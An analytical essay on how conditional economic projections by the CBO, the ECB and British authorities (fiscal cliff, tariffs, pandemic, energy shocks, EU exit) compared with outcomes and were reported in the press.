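Most of the cliff never happened, so this does not show that the baseline was wrong about it. The projected fall of 0.5% depended on the full tightening, and no one can observe what the economy would have done in that case. The unemployment figures do suggest that CBO was too pessimistic about unemployment for reasons that had little to do with the January law. Actual policy was roughly between CBO's two paths, so if the rest of the forecast had been right, unemployment should have ended up between 8% and 9%. It was well below 8%.

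### When readers control the condition

Congress was the main reader of these projections, and it could also change the laws on which they were based. CBO's warning may have contributed to the January deal, but how much is unclear, since lawmakers had many other reasons not to raise most people's taxes. Because a projection might influence Congress in this way, an unconditional forecast is awkward to publish.

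Suppose growth will be −0.5% if the tightening goes ahead and 1.7% if Congress cancels it. Suppose also that bad forecasts spur Congress to act. With invented odds, the chance that it cancels the tightening is 90% after a published forecast of −0.5%, and falls by 25 percentage points for each extra point of growth in the forecast. If CBO predicted −0.5%, expected growth would be:

(0.9 × 1.7) + (0.1 × −0.5) = 1.48%

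So CBO would no longer believe its own forecast after publishing it. If it published 1.48% instead, Congress would relax, the chance of action would drop to about 40%, and expected growth would be only 0.4%. The only forecast that would still match expected growth after publication is about 0.8%, but actual growth would differ from that whether or not Congress acted. Publishing it would also leave the chance of action at 58%, well below the 90% under the bleak forecast.

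The two conditional projections do not have this problem. If CBO projects growth of −0.5% with the tightening and 1.7% without it, both projections can be right whatever Congress does.

### Expiring tax cuts and changing tariffs

A similar gap opened in January 2025. Most of the individual income tax cuts in a 2017 law were due to end that December. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) therefore projected that revenue would rise from 17.1% of GDP in 2025 to 18.2% in 2027, and that the deficit would fall from 6.2% to 5.2%. Congress extended the tax cuts in July, as part of a larger law. CBO estimated that the whole law would add $4.1 trillion to deficits over ten years, including interest.

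Readers of CBO's 2023 report on alternative assumptions had some warning, because it estimated that extending the individual tax cuts would cost $2.5 trillion over ten years, before interest. The two totals differ because they cover different policies and years.

Tariffs were a harder case, because the president can change them without a vote in Congress and courts can strike them down. CBO (2026) released the next baseline on 11 February and assumed that trade policy would stay as it was on 20 November 2025. On that assumption, higher tariffs reduced deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years. The Supreme Court was already considering whether many of the tariffs were legal, and AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* noted on the day of the release that the Court's decision might change the figures.

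Nine days later the Court struck down the tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers. In March, CBO estimated that losing them would add $2 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2036 (Fortune, 2026). Yet *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), the CBO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 11 March, repeated the February figures, including the $3.0 trillion from tariffs. The testimony gave the November date for trade policy, so it was accurate as a conditional projection, but the condition was already known to have failed. The administration was meanwhile bringing in replacement tariffs. In April Swagel suggested that the net cost might be $1.1 trillion, but said that CBO was not yet comfortable with a long-term estimate.

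The deficit for fiscal year 2026 shows how a failed condition can mix with ordinary forecast error:

| | Deficit, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|
| February baseline | $1.85 trillion |
| CBO's August estimate | $2.1 trillion |
| Actual | $1.99 trillion |

CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026) attributes the August increase to tariff revenue about $250 billion lower than expected, partly offset by higher income and payroll taxes. The final deficit, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), was about $140 billion above the baseline but about $100 billion below the August estimate. CBO already knew of the ruling when it made that estimate, with only two months of the fiscal year left, so the failed tariff assumption cannot explain the second error.

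### How the figures reached the public

News outlets often dropped the condition from their headlines. In August 2025 CBO estimated that higher tariffs would reduce deficits by $4 trillion through 2035 if they stayed in place. Three headlines used "will" and left out the condition: Axios' *Tariffs will lower deficits by $4 trillion over a decade, CBO says* (2025), The Fiscal Times' *Trump's Tariffs Will Cut Deficits by $4 Trillion Over 10 Years* (2025) and the Washington Examiner's *Trump tariffs will reduce deficits by $4 trillion over next decade*. The Examiner added "if maintained" in its first sentence, and The Fiscal Times gave the condition in its second paragraph. Six months later the Supreme Court removed a large part of the tariffs, so the condition no longer held.

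Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion* (2026) used more careful wording, perhaps because Swagel had been so open about his uncertainty. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Will Top $2 Trillion This Year, CBO Says* (2026) fairly summarized CBO's August estimate, but the deficit ended up just under $2 trillion.

Budget specialists also drop qualifiers when they summarize. CBO's February 2026 report says that debt rises to 120% of GDP "in CBO's projections", and its next paragraph explains that the projections assume current law. CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) says "Debt will reach a record 120%". The House Budget Committee's summary (2026) also leaves current law out of its opening, which gives a higher figure of 136.4% of GDP because it uses gross debt, which includes what the government owes to its own trust funds.

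### Whether the baseline misleads by default

Critics argue that CBO's most prominent projection is one that few people believe. National Review's *The Court Ruled. Now the CBO Needs to Update Its Revenue Projections* lists "various optimistic assumptions", including that temporary tax cuts will end on time and planned spending cuts will happen, and says that not all of them will come true. If Congress usually extends tax cuts, the baseline will tend to show too little debt. CRFB calculated that debt in 2036 would be 131% of GDP instead of 120% if tariffs fell, Congress extended temporary tax cuts, and expired health insurance subsidies returned.

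The rules can also make the outlook worse by carrying some one-off spending forward. In 2023 CBO found that its baseline included $228 billion of spending that Congress had not provided, because the rules extended temporary funding for infrastructure and public safety.

CBO's main answer is that the baseline is a benchmark, and that readers who want other assumptions can look them up in its tables, which cover ten alternatives in the 2023 report. Freezing annual funding would reduce deficits the most, by $2.4 trillion over ten years, and extending the individual tax cuts would increase them the most, by $2.5 trillion. The tables are useful, but they leave out any effect on the economy, which CBO says could be significant for some of the policies. Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* accepts the tables as a way to compensate for what it calls a shortcoming of the baseline.

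CBO also argued in its 2005 brief that the current-law assumption had not made its economic forecasts worse on average than other forecasters'. Changes in fiscal policy often take time to affect the economy, and the Federal Reserve may offset them. This is a reasonable defence of the growth figures in ordinary years, but a weak one of the deficit figures, which a change in tax law affects directly, or of the forecasts for a year like 2013.

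When CBO reviews its budget errors, it identifies the part that came from later policy changes. In testimony about its May 2022 projections, CBO (2024) attributed roughly $125 billion of its underestimate of spending to student loan changes that the Education Department made after the projections were complete. About $60 billion more came from unusual costs after four bank failures, which CBO would not have predicted under any assumption about the law.

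For long-run deficits, assumptions about policy can matter more than the economic forecast. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) presents four less favourable economic scenarios, which add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. The tariff ruling alone changed the projected deficit by about five times as much as the largest of these. CBO chose the size of the economic changes, so the comparison doesn't show how bad a real downturn could be. But it suggests that alternative laws deserve at least as much space as alternative economic conditions. In August 2012, CBO's summary showed growth, unemployment and debt under both current law and an alternative set of laws. Its 2025 and 2026 summaries show only the current-law path.

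## The European Central Bank's mild, adverse and severe branches

No law fixes the ECB's assumptions as one does CBO's, so ECB staff decide which conditions each branch tests. For years they regularly published ranges around their projections but added scenarios only occasionally. Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025), four ECB economists, write in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios* that this changed with the pandemic. Staff have published sets of branches after three large shocks: the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the war in the Middle East in 2026.

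The results of the first two can be compared with what happened:

| | Mild | Baseline | Adverse | Severe | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 (%), projected in June 2020 | −5.9 | −8.7 | – | −12.6 | about −6 |
| Inflation in 2022 (%), projected in March 2022 | – | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

The actual figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Its first estimates of the 2020 fall in output were between 6.5% and 7%, and it later revised them to a smaller fall.

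### Building a mild branch in June 2020

The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2020* (2020) appeared as governments were starting to lift the first lockdowns. Each branch began with a story about the virus, which staff then translated into economic assumptions and results:

| | Mild | Baseline | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus | Contained, no resurgence | Some resurgence | Strong resurgence |
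| Restrictions | Lifted swiftly | Some last until a medical solution in mid-2021 | Strict ones last until mid-2021 |
| Foreign demand, 2020 | around −8% | −15.1% | around −22% |
| Output, second quarter of 2020 | around −10% | −13% | around −16% |
| Output, third quarter of 2020 | around +10% | +8.3% | around +5% |
| Output in 2022, compared with the March 2020 projections | almost the same | about 4% lower | about 9½% lower |
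| Inflation, 2022 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Staff used the story about the virus to set how long restrictions would last, then judged how well firms and households would adapt and how much lasting damage bankruptcies and job losses would do. They applied the same story to the rest of the world to estimate demand for European exports, and adjusted lending rates and government support to fit each branch.

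The mild branch was optimistic only by comparison with the other two. In it, output fell 10% in one quarter, more than twice the previous quarter's 3.8% fall, which was the steepest on record. Much of its optimism was about the recovery. If output in the first quarter is 100, the mild branch falls to 90, recovers to 99 and ends the year at about 102, since staff assumed growth of about 3% in the last quarter. The severe branch falls to 84, recovers to 88 and ends at about 91. The gap between the two grows from 6 points to 11 after the lockdowns end.

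The mild branch assumed good news only about the virus and its consequences. Staff used the same oil prices, share prices, exchange rates and monetary policy in all three branches, so that the differences between them came from the virus. This makes the branches easier to interpret, but it also made the range for inflation too narrow. In a separate exercise, staff varied only the oil price, using option prices to find paths that traders thought moderately low or moderately high (the 25th and 75th percentiles). Inflation in 2021 would have been 0.0% on the low path and 1.4% on the high one, compared with 0.4% in the severe branch and 1.1% in the mild one. Ordinary uncertainty about oil therefore changed projected inflation for that year more than the difference between containing the virus and failing to contain it. Actual inflation in 2021 was 2.6%, higher than in any of these cases.

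Growth in 2020 ended up close to the mild branch, even though infections surged again in the autumn and governments brought back restrictions, much as the severe branch had assumed. Output had fallen by about 12% in the second quarter and then rebounded by about 12% in the third, a faster recovery than even the mild branch had. The economy seems to have coped with the virus much better than staff had expected. By September staff had become more pessimistic about the mild branch, in which the ECB (2020) now projected a fall of 7.2%, further from the eventual figure than the original 5.9%.

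### Inflation above the severe branch in 2022

The ECB (2022) published its next major set two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, this time without an optimistic branch. The baseline assumed that disruption to energy supplies would be temporary and that global supply chains would not suffer much. The adverse branch assumed stricter sanctions and a complete, lengthy halt to Russian gas, which had supplied 35% of the euro area's gas in 2020. Some factories would have to cut production.

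The severe branch kept these assumptions but made the economy react more strongly to them. It made gas prices twice as sensitive to the loss of Russian supplies, tripled the financial shock, and assumed larger second-round effects, which are the further rises in wages and prices that follow an initial rise in costs.

Inflation in 2022 was 8.4%, 1.3 percentage points above the severe branch. The gap was wider in 2023, when inflation was 5.4%, compared with 2.7% in the severe branch. Yet the economy grew by about 3.5% in 2022, close to the baseline's 3.7% and well above the severe branch's 2.3%. None of the three branches combined such high inflation with such solid growth.

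Staff had written that "more negative scenarios could be designed" than the severe branch, and warned that the war might also raise food prices, an effect the branches did not include. They had taken their energy prices from markets on 28 February, and prices rose significantly before publication. They said the two alternative branches reflected these higher prices, but a baseline that is too low for other reasons lowers every branch measured from it.

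The conditions of the severe branch did not fully hold either. Russia reduced its gas deliveries in stages during 2022 but never stopped them entirely, so the outcome is not a direct test of a complete halt. But a smaller loss of gas should have meant less inflation than in the severe branch, especially as governments spent heavily to hold down energy bills. Other causes, such as food prices and the reopening after the pandemic, explain some of the excess inflation. The model was probably also at fault. In its June 2026 projections, the ECB traced its errors of 2021–24 to a model in which energy costs had too little effect on other prices, and expectations and wages responded too weakly to inflation.

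### Why the baseline missed the surge

ECB staff take the energy prices in their baseline from futures markets. In March 2022 this gave them an average oil price of $92.6 a barrel for that year, falling to $77.2 by 2024. Anyone can check futures prices, and using them spares a central bank from predicting the course of a war. But they reflect only what traders know and expect at the time. The December 2021 baseline, which used futures prices from before the invasion, projected inflation of 3.2% in 2022.

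After a supply disruption, oil and gas futures are often cheaper than oil and gas for immediate delivery, because traders expect supplies to recover. A baseline that uses futures prices will show inflation falling almost automatically. Suppose energy makes up a tenth of household spending and its price rises from 100 to 140 in a year, which adds 4 points to inflation. If the price stays at 140, energy adds nothing the following year. If it falls to 120, as futures prices might imply, energy takes about 1.4 points off inflation, although it still costs more than before the shock.

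In June 2026 the ECB calculated that holding oil and gas prices at their May levels, instead of letting them fall with futures, would have raised its inflation projection for 2027 from 2.3% to 3.3%.

Ciccarelli and colleagues argue that the central projections could not have foreseen the 2022 surge because they depended on futures prices. That argument is convincing for energy prices, but it doesn't explain the whole error. Core inflation averaged 3.9% in 2022, while the March baseline projected 2.6%. Higher energy prices raised many core prices too, but the model's weak response to energy costs would have been a problem even with the right oil and gas prices.

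### What sensitivity analysis leaves out

The oil exercise of June 2020 is an example of sensitivity analysis, in which staff change one assumption at a time and leave the rest of the projection unchanged. A scenario changes several assumptions together, and can also change how the economy reacts. Each euro added to the gas price has the same effect in a sensitivity analysis whether the price doubles or rises slightly, but in a scenario staff can assume that firms pass on a large increase faster than a small one, or that frightened households save more.

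Ciccarelli and colleagues conclude that sensitivity analysis could not have foreseen the surge in inflation in 2022, while the scenarios "did foresee this", with inflation at 7% in the March round and around 8% in the June and September rounds.

The scenarios were clearly more useful, but it is too strong to say they foresaw the inflation. The March set came out after the invasion, and even its severe branch was too low on inflation. By June, monthly inflation was already above 8%, so projecting around 8% for the year was much less of an achievement. The June set had a single "downside scenario", in which the ECB projected growth of 1.3% in 2022 and a fall of 1.7% in 2023. This scenario was close on inflation but far too pessimistic about output, which grew in both years.

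Sensitivity analysis also failed partly because staff moved the assumptions too little. The June 2020 exercise covered only the middle half of the outcomes that option prices implied, and a range that narrow will miss an extreme event however good the model is. By 2026 staff also showed the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Two designs for the 2026 energy shock

In March 2026, soon after war broke out in the Middle East, the ECB (2026) based its adverse and severe scenarios on physical losses of energy supply. The adverse scenario assumed disruption to 40% of the oil and liquefied natural gas that passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The severe scenario assumed 60%, along with serious damage to energy infrastructure. Staff then translated these losses into prices using published estimates of how strongly prices react to lost supply. Oil peaked at $119 a barrel in the adverse scenario and $145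 in the severe one, compared with about $90 in the baseline.

In June the ECB started from prices instead. The adverse scenario used the 75th percentile of the oil and gas prices implied by options, and the severe scenario used the 95th. Staff added a milder scenario at the 25th percentile.

| Inflation (%) | Milder | Baseline | Adverse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, projected in March | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
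| 2026, projected in June | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2027, projected in March | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 2027, projected in June | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The March set had no milder scenario as such, so the figures in that column come from projections that staff had prepared using energy prices from a week earlier, before the outlook worsened. The ECB's Governing Council supported publishing them to illustrate a faster end to the disruption, according to Debrecen Sun's *Summary of the ECB Governing Council Monetary Policy Meeting (18–19 March 2026)* (2026).

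The March scenarios specified which event would cause the high prices, but not how unusual traders thought such prices were. The June scenarios included the traders' view but didn't tie the prices to a specific event, so the document could say only that the severe price path "may also reflect" a long war with significant damage to oil and gas facilities.

The percentiles are not probabilities of the scenarios, either. The options market implies a 5% chance that the price on a given date will exceed the 95th percentile. The severe scenario assumes that prices stay that high for more than two years, and that uncertainty is greater and wages react more strongly. Staff gave the scenarios no probabilities in either round, though Fonseca (2026), in *Narratives and risks*, has since applied quantitative tools for evaluating scenarios to the same conflict.

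The June design does allow a direct comparison with sensitivity analysis, because staff ran both on the same percentiles:

| Energy prices | Effect on 2027 inflation, energy prices alone | Effect on 2027 inflation, full scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile (milder) | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 75th percentile (adverse) | +0.6 points | +0.7 points |
| 95th percentile (severe) | +2.1 points | +3.0 points |

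Staff changed only energy prices in the milder scenario and made no additional assumptions, so it is a sensitivity analysis even though it is called a scenario. It is also a much simpler optimistic branch than the one of June 2020. In the severe scenario, the additional assumptions make a difference of about 0.9 points, though some of that may come from the models, since staff averaged several for the sensitivity analysis and used one for the scenarios.

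All three scenarios assume that interest rates follow the path markets expected at the time, whatever happens to inflation. Federal Reserve staff usually let rates respond according to a policy rule, so an ECB scenario will tend to show more inflation than a Fed scenario with the same shock. The 5.3% inflation in the severe scenario is therefore closer to what would happen if the ECB did not react than to what it would allow. The ECB did raise rates twice by September 2026. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said then that the latest increase was appropriate for all three of the scenarios it was about to publish (Il Foglio, 2026). On that view, the ECB did not need to know which scenario was right before raising rates.

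So far, energy prices have been higher than in the baselines. In April Lagarde said the economy was between the baseline and the more negative scenarios, according to razomua.media's *Eurozone at a Crossroads* (2026). On the day of the September decision, Il Foglio put the European gas price at nearly €80 per megawatt-hour. In the June scenarios, the average price for that quarter was €60 in the adverse case and €98 in the severe one.

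Inflation was 4.0% in October and an estimated 3.7% in November, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). Both figures were above the June baseline's peak of 3.4%. But core inflation was only 2.4% in November, the same as before the war. Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, wrote that firms were still absorbing much of the energy cost in their profit margins and might only be delaying price rises.

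The low core figure does not yet rule out the worse scenarios, because core inflation for 2026 was 2.4% or 2.5% in every branch of the June set. The branches diverge only in 2027, when core inflation ranges from 2.3% in the milder scenario to 3.8% in the severe one.

### Labels, placement and press coverage

The ECB's labels have changed from round to round. investingLive's *ECB notes in a pre-release of its economic bulletin* reported that in spring 2020 the bank described falls in output of about 5%, 8% and 12% as mild, medium and severe scenarios. The June projections a few weeks later had similar figures, but the middle path was now the baseline, although the uncertainty had hardly changed. ForexLive's *ECB cuts 2020 GDP forecast to -8.7%, lowers inflation forecasts* (2020) then called this baseline a forecast.

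A label also describes the shock, so a scenario's results may not match its label in every year. In the March 2026 set, the adverse scenario had lower inflation in 2028 than the baseline (1.6% compared with 2.1%) because energy prices fell back from such a high level. The severe scenario had the fastest growth that year, as wages caught up with prices.

In 2020 and 2022 staff put the scenarios in a separate box in the middle of the document and summarized them in the overview. In 2026 they put them beside the baseline in the first table and gave them their own section. In June 2020 and March 2026 staff also removed the usual uncertainty bands from their charts, because they judged past errors a poor guide to such unusual conditions, and referred readers to the scenarios instead. This was reasonable, but it may encourage people to treat the outer branches as limits, which they were not in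 2022. The Bank of England went further during the 2026 shock and published scenarios without a central forecast.

A national central bank did not publish its severe scenario, according to a footnote to the ECB's country figures for June 2020.

Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, has complained that most people who follow the bank look only at its point forecast for inflation two to three years ahead and neglect its scenarios and sensitivity analyses. MNI's *Pay More Attention To ECB Scenarios* reported her speech, which she gave as the ECB approached a round of rate cuts, well before the 2026 war. She preferred scenarios to a "dot plot", the Federal Reserve's chart of where each of its policymakers expects interest rates to go.

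Some coverage in March 2022 supports her. RTTNews' *ECB Warns Of Substantial Risk To Outlook Due To War* opened with the rise in the inflation "forecast" and gave the baseline for all three years before turning to the scenarios. But La Prensa Latina's *ECB says inflation could shoot past 7% in 2022 amid volatile growth* (2022) took its headline from the severe branch. The article made clear that this was the worst case and the baseline was 5.1%, and the "could" in the headline was accurate.

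By March 2026 attention had shifted further towards the scenarios. investingLive (2026) led with the inflation that would follow a 60% disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and said the most important information was not in the baseline. ABN AMRO's *ECB has moved to a tightening bias* also described the scenarios as perhaps more interesting than the projections. The scenarios' new position in the first table may have drawn attention to them, but so may the size of the shock, and a few articles cannot show which mattered more.

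## British scenarios for leaving the European Union, 2016 and 2018

Two sets of British scenarios appeared just before their readers had to decide whether the event would happen, whereas the ECB's readers could do nothing about a virus or a war. On 23 May 2016, a month before the referendum, the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury (2016), published its analysis of a vote to leave the European Union (EU). The Bank of England published scenarios for the exit itself on 28 November 2018, two weeks before members of Parliament (MPs) were due to vote on the deal that Theresa May's government had negotiated.

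### The Treasury's two branches

The Treasury expected that a vote to leave would weaken the economy in three ways. Firms and households would cut spending because they expected to be poorer in the long run. They would also postpone decisions until they knew what the new arrangements were. Investors would demand higher returns on British assets, which would make borrowing more expensive.

To estimate the effect of uncertainty, Treasury staff averaged six measures, such as share-price volatility and a survey of consumers, into one index. They used over 25 years of data to estimate how the economy had responded when the index rose, then fed all three effects into a model of the world economy.

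| | Shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | |
| Future trade with the EU | Negotiated agreement | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules only |
| Rise in uncertainty, lasting two years | 1 standard deviation | 1.5 standard deviations |
| Rise in companies' borrowing rates | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Bank of England's interest rate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| *Results, compared with a vote to remain* | | |
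| GDP after two years | −3.6% | −6.0% |
| Unemployment | +520,000 people | +820,000 people |
| House prices | −10% | −18% |
| The pound | −12% | −15% |

The results are differences from a rising baseline. The economy grew by 4.3% over the two years in that baseline, according to Treasury & Risk's *Brexit could spark yearlong recession* (2016), so in the shock branch it would end up slightly larger than at the time of the vote. House prices in the severe branch would be 18% below the baseline but only about 10% below their May 2016 level. That implies a baseline rise of about 10% (0.90 ÷ 0.82), so house prices in the shock branch, at 10% below the baseline, would end up roughly where they started.

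The recession in the shock branch was also very shallow, with output falling by 0.1% in each of four quarters. A recession is usually defined as two consecutive quarters of falling output. The economist Andrew Lilico pointed out in The Spectator that if output had instead fallen by 0.2% in the first and third quarters and stayed flat in the second and fourth, the loss would have been the same without any recession.

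### From scenarios to facts

On page 36, the Treasury says it is comparing scenarios with a baseline "rather than trying to produce a forecast". But in the foreword, George Osborne, the chancellor (finance minister), promises "the facts" and writes, "Now we know the short-term shock too". Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who reviewed the work, called the figures "reasonable estimates of the likely size" of the impact, which is how people describe a forecast. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* covers how the Treasury produced its figures but does not assess the assumptions or results.

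The headline and first sentence of HM Treasury's news release, *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost*, contain no mention of scenarios. In his launch speech, *HM Treasury analysis on the immediate economic impact of leaving the EU*, Osborne introduced the results with "This is what happens if Britain leaves", warned of a "DIY recession", and said that "at least half a million jobs would be lost". He could present the shock scenario's results as a minimum because the Treasury had called that scenario's assumptions cautious and had published no milder scenario.

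News outlets mostly reported the Treasury's scenarios as forecasts. BBC News' *EU referendum* said in its headline that Brexit "would spark year-long recession" and used "forecasts" and "predicts" in the text. Public Finance's *EU exit will see economy shrink and unemployment increase, Treasury warns* used "will". City A.M.'s *Brexit could cut sterling by 15 per cent and cost 800k jobs* took its figures from the severe scenario but used "could". Costas Milas, a finance professor, also wrote that the Treasury was "forecasting" a downturn.

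All of these headlines stated the main condition, that Britain would leave, whereas the American tariff headlines of 2025 left theirs out. But the British headlines omitted the other assumptions, about uncertainty, borrowing costs and interest rates, so once Britain voted to leave, readers could reasonably expect the recession.

### After the referendum

Britain voted to leave on 23 June 2016, and no recession followed. House prices kept rising, though more slowly. Unemployment fell to a 45-year low of 3.8% by 2019, according to Malay Mail (2019). The pound dropped sharply, and in November 2018 it was still 9% below its May 2016 level, close to the 12% fall in the shock scenario.

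The Treasury's GDP figure was a difference from a baseline, so continued growth does not by itself prove it wrong. The Bank of England's *EU withdrawal scenarios and monetary and financial stability* (2018) found that output in the third quarter of 2018 was 1% below what the Bank had forecast in May 2016, when it assumed that Britain would stay. The world economy had grown faster than expected, so the vote probably reduced output by more than 1%. The investment bank UBS estimated the loss at 2.1%. The Treasury was right that leaving would reduce output, but the loss after two years was well short of its 3.6% figure.

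Two conditions of the Treasury's scenario were not met. The Treasury based its analysis on the formal process of leaving starting straight after the vote, as the prime minister, David Cameron, had said voters would expect. Cameron resigned instead, and the government gave formal notice only in March 2017, nine months after the vote. The Treasury also held interest rates fixed, but the Bank of England cut its rate from 0.5% to 0.25% in August 2016, resumed buying bonds, and reduced the extra capital that banks had to hold so that they could keep lending.

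The delay is a weak explanation, since the economy also kept growing after the government gave notice. The Bank's response probably explains more. Its quarter-point rate cut was small compared with the 1.3-point rise in companies' borrowing rates that the Treasury had assumed, but its bond purchases make the total effect hard to judge.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from a mistaken assumption about how people would react. The Bank's 2018 paper puts the rise in uncertainty around the referendum at about 1.5 standard deviations, as large as in the Treasury's severe scenario. The two indexes may not be identical, but the comparison suggests uncertainty did jump, and either faded sooner or did less damage than the Treasury had assumed. Borrowing conditions turned out easier than the Bank had expected before the vote, while the Treasury had assumed they would tighten.

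The Treasury can fairly say that the date of formal notice and the Bank's decisions were outside its analysis. But it had presented a rise in uncertainty and borrowing costs as a consequence of the vote, so if they did not rise as it described, its analysis was wrong about the vote's effects.

### The Bank's disruptive and disorderly exits

The Bank's paper contains two scenarios in which Britain leaves with May's deal and two in which it leaves in March 2019 with no deal and no transition period. The no-deal scenarios were mainly for the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which checks whether the financial system could withstand severe shocks. Unlike the Federal Reserve's stress tests, these scenarios had no rule setting how severe they should be.

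| Assumption | Disruptive | Disorderly |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with the EU | Tariffs and customs checks | Tariffs and customs checks |
| The EU's trade deals with other countries | Britain keeps their benefits | Britain loses them |
| Borders | Some delays | Severe disruption |
| Rise in uncertainty | 1.5 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| Rise in loan rates beyond the Bank's own rate | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
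| Peak in the Bank's own rate | 1.8% | 5.5% |

The assumption about speed had the least evidence behind it. Economists have studied many countries that lowered trade barriers, but hardly any rich ones that raised them. The Bank's staff assumed that raising barriers would have effects as large as lowering them and that, in the no-deal scenarios, the effects would arrive faster. The closest precedent they could find was New Zealand, which lost its preferential access to the British market in 1973.

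The Bank set the results beside its latest stress test for banks and the 2008 financial crisis:

| | Fall in GDP | Peak unemployment | Peak inflation | Fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive exit | 3% | 5¾% | 4¼% | 14% |
| Disorderly exit | 8% | 7½% | 6½% | 30% |
| 2018 stress test | 4¾% | 9½% | 5% | 33% |
| 2008 crisis | 6¼% | 8% | 4¾% | 17% |

In the disorderly scenario, output falls further than in 2008 but unemployment peaks lower, because much of the damage is to supply. Blocked ports make workers less productive, so output falls even where people keep their jobs. A 25% fall in the pound and new tariffs push up prices, and interest rates then rise during the slump under a policy rule.

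Unlike the Treasury's figures, these are falls from the starting level. The 30% fall in house prices therefore compares with about 10% in the Treasury's severe branch, not 18%. The Bank also described the same disorderly path as leaving GDP 10½% below its pre-referendum trend and 7¾% below the Bank's forecast at the time, both at the end of 2023.

### The "F" word

The Bank labelled its figures much more carefully than the Treasury did. The first page of its summary describes them as "scenarios not forecasts", and the paper repeats the point several times. A reporter at the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2018) still asked about "these forecasts", and the governor, Mark Carney, replied that they were "scenarios, scenarios, scenarios".

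A week later, on 4 December, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Carney to explain the difference. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he said that a scenario was "not what we think is the most likely thing to happen". He said the worst case had a low probability but gave no figure, and he left it to MPs to judge the chance of leaving without a deal.

The next day Andrew Sentance, a former member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, told MPs on the Treasury Committee that people who read about the figures in the press would miss the distinction. He then called the figures forecasts himself. When the chair corrected him, he replied that a scenario is technically "a forecast conditioned on a set of assumptions" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 5 December 2018).

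Before publication, MNI expected the Bank to avoid "headline-grabbing point estimates", but the 8% fall and the 5.5% interest rate were both estimates of that kind. Even when reporting the Bank's defence of its scenarios, Gard called them "forecasts" in the headline, *Carney and Hammond Defend Brexit Forecasts* (2018).

### A branch that never happened

Britain left on 31 January 2020 with a withdrawal agreement and a transition period, so neither no-deal scenario took place and, as with the fiscal cliff, no one can check them against the outcome. Even a no-deal exit would have been a poor test of the disorderly scenario. If output had fallen by 4%, the Bank could have replied that the worst case had not happened because the ports had kept working and markets had stayed calm.

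The "Less Close" partnership, one of the deal scenarios, came closer to what happened. It assumed that Britain would trade with the EU without tariffs but with customs checks from 2021, much as it has done since. The Bank put output in this scenario 3¾% below the pre-referendum trend by the end of 2023, but the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock make that figure very hard to compare with the outcome.

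Critics could still dispute the assumptions at the time. The MP Charlie Elphicke asked Carney for evidence that lorries would queue at Dover. Carney said that Bank staff had interviewed people who ran the ports, and that the ports were "not fully ready", according to PoliticsHome's *Bank of England chief Mark Carney hits back* (2018). Sentance objected to the 5.5% interest rate because the Bank had not raised rates sharply when inflation passed 5% in 2008 and 2011. His objection is fair, since the rate rises deepened the slump in the scenario. Carney and his deputy Ben Broadbent answered that earlier shocks had mainly hit demand, according to MNI's *BOE hard Brexit risks sharply higher bank rate*. They added that it was foolish to assume the Bank would cut rates again as it had in 2016.

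In September 2019, with a no-deal exit still possible, the Bank made its worst case milder:

| Worst case | November 2018 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP | 8% | 5.5% |
| Peak unemployment | 7.5% | 7% |
| Peak inflation | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) gives Carney's reasons for the revision. Border preparations had advanced, and Britain and the EU had made temporary arrangements for some financial services. The government had also announced much lower tariffs on food. These added only 0.3 percentage points to food prices in the scenario, compared with about 5 under the EU tariffs the Bank had applied in November. The revision shows how quickly a worst case can go out of date when people have time to prepare for it. Because most of the reasons were changes in conditions, it does not show that the 2018 figures were wrong when the Bank published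 them.

### The charge of persuasion

In 2016 the government told MPs that the analysis provided "yet further evidence" for its belief that Britain should stay in the EU (Parallel Parliament, 2016). Lilico blamed the recession claim on "raw politics". The Treasury's modelling was not necessarily dishonest, but ministers were openly using it to campaign, and they chose the wording.

The charge against the Bank was more serious, because it is supposed to be independent. A reporter asked Carney whether the Bank was part of "Project Fear", the Leave side's name for economic warnings. Some opponents of May's deal suggested the Bank had rushed the scenarios out to help her, which Carney denied (BusinessLIVE's *You wanted Brexit report, you got it, Carney tells MPs*, 2018). Sentance supported staying in the EU, but he too said the Bank was "undermining its credibility and independence" (Morningstar's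 *Bank of England Brexit Warning Sparks Controversy*).

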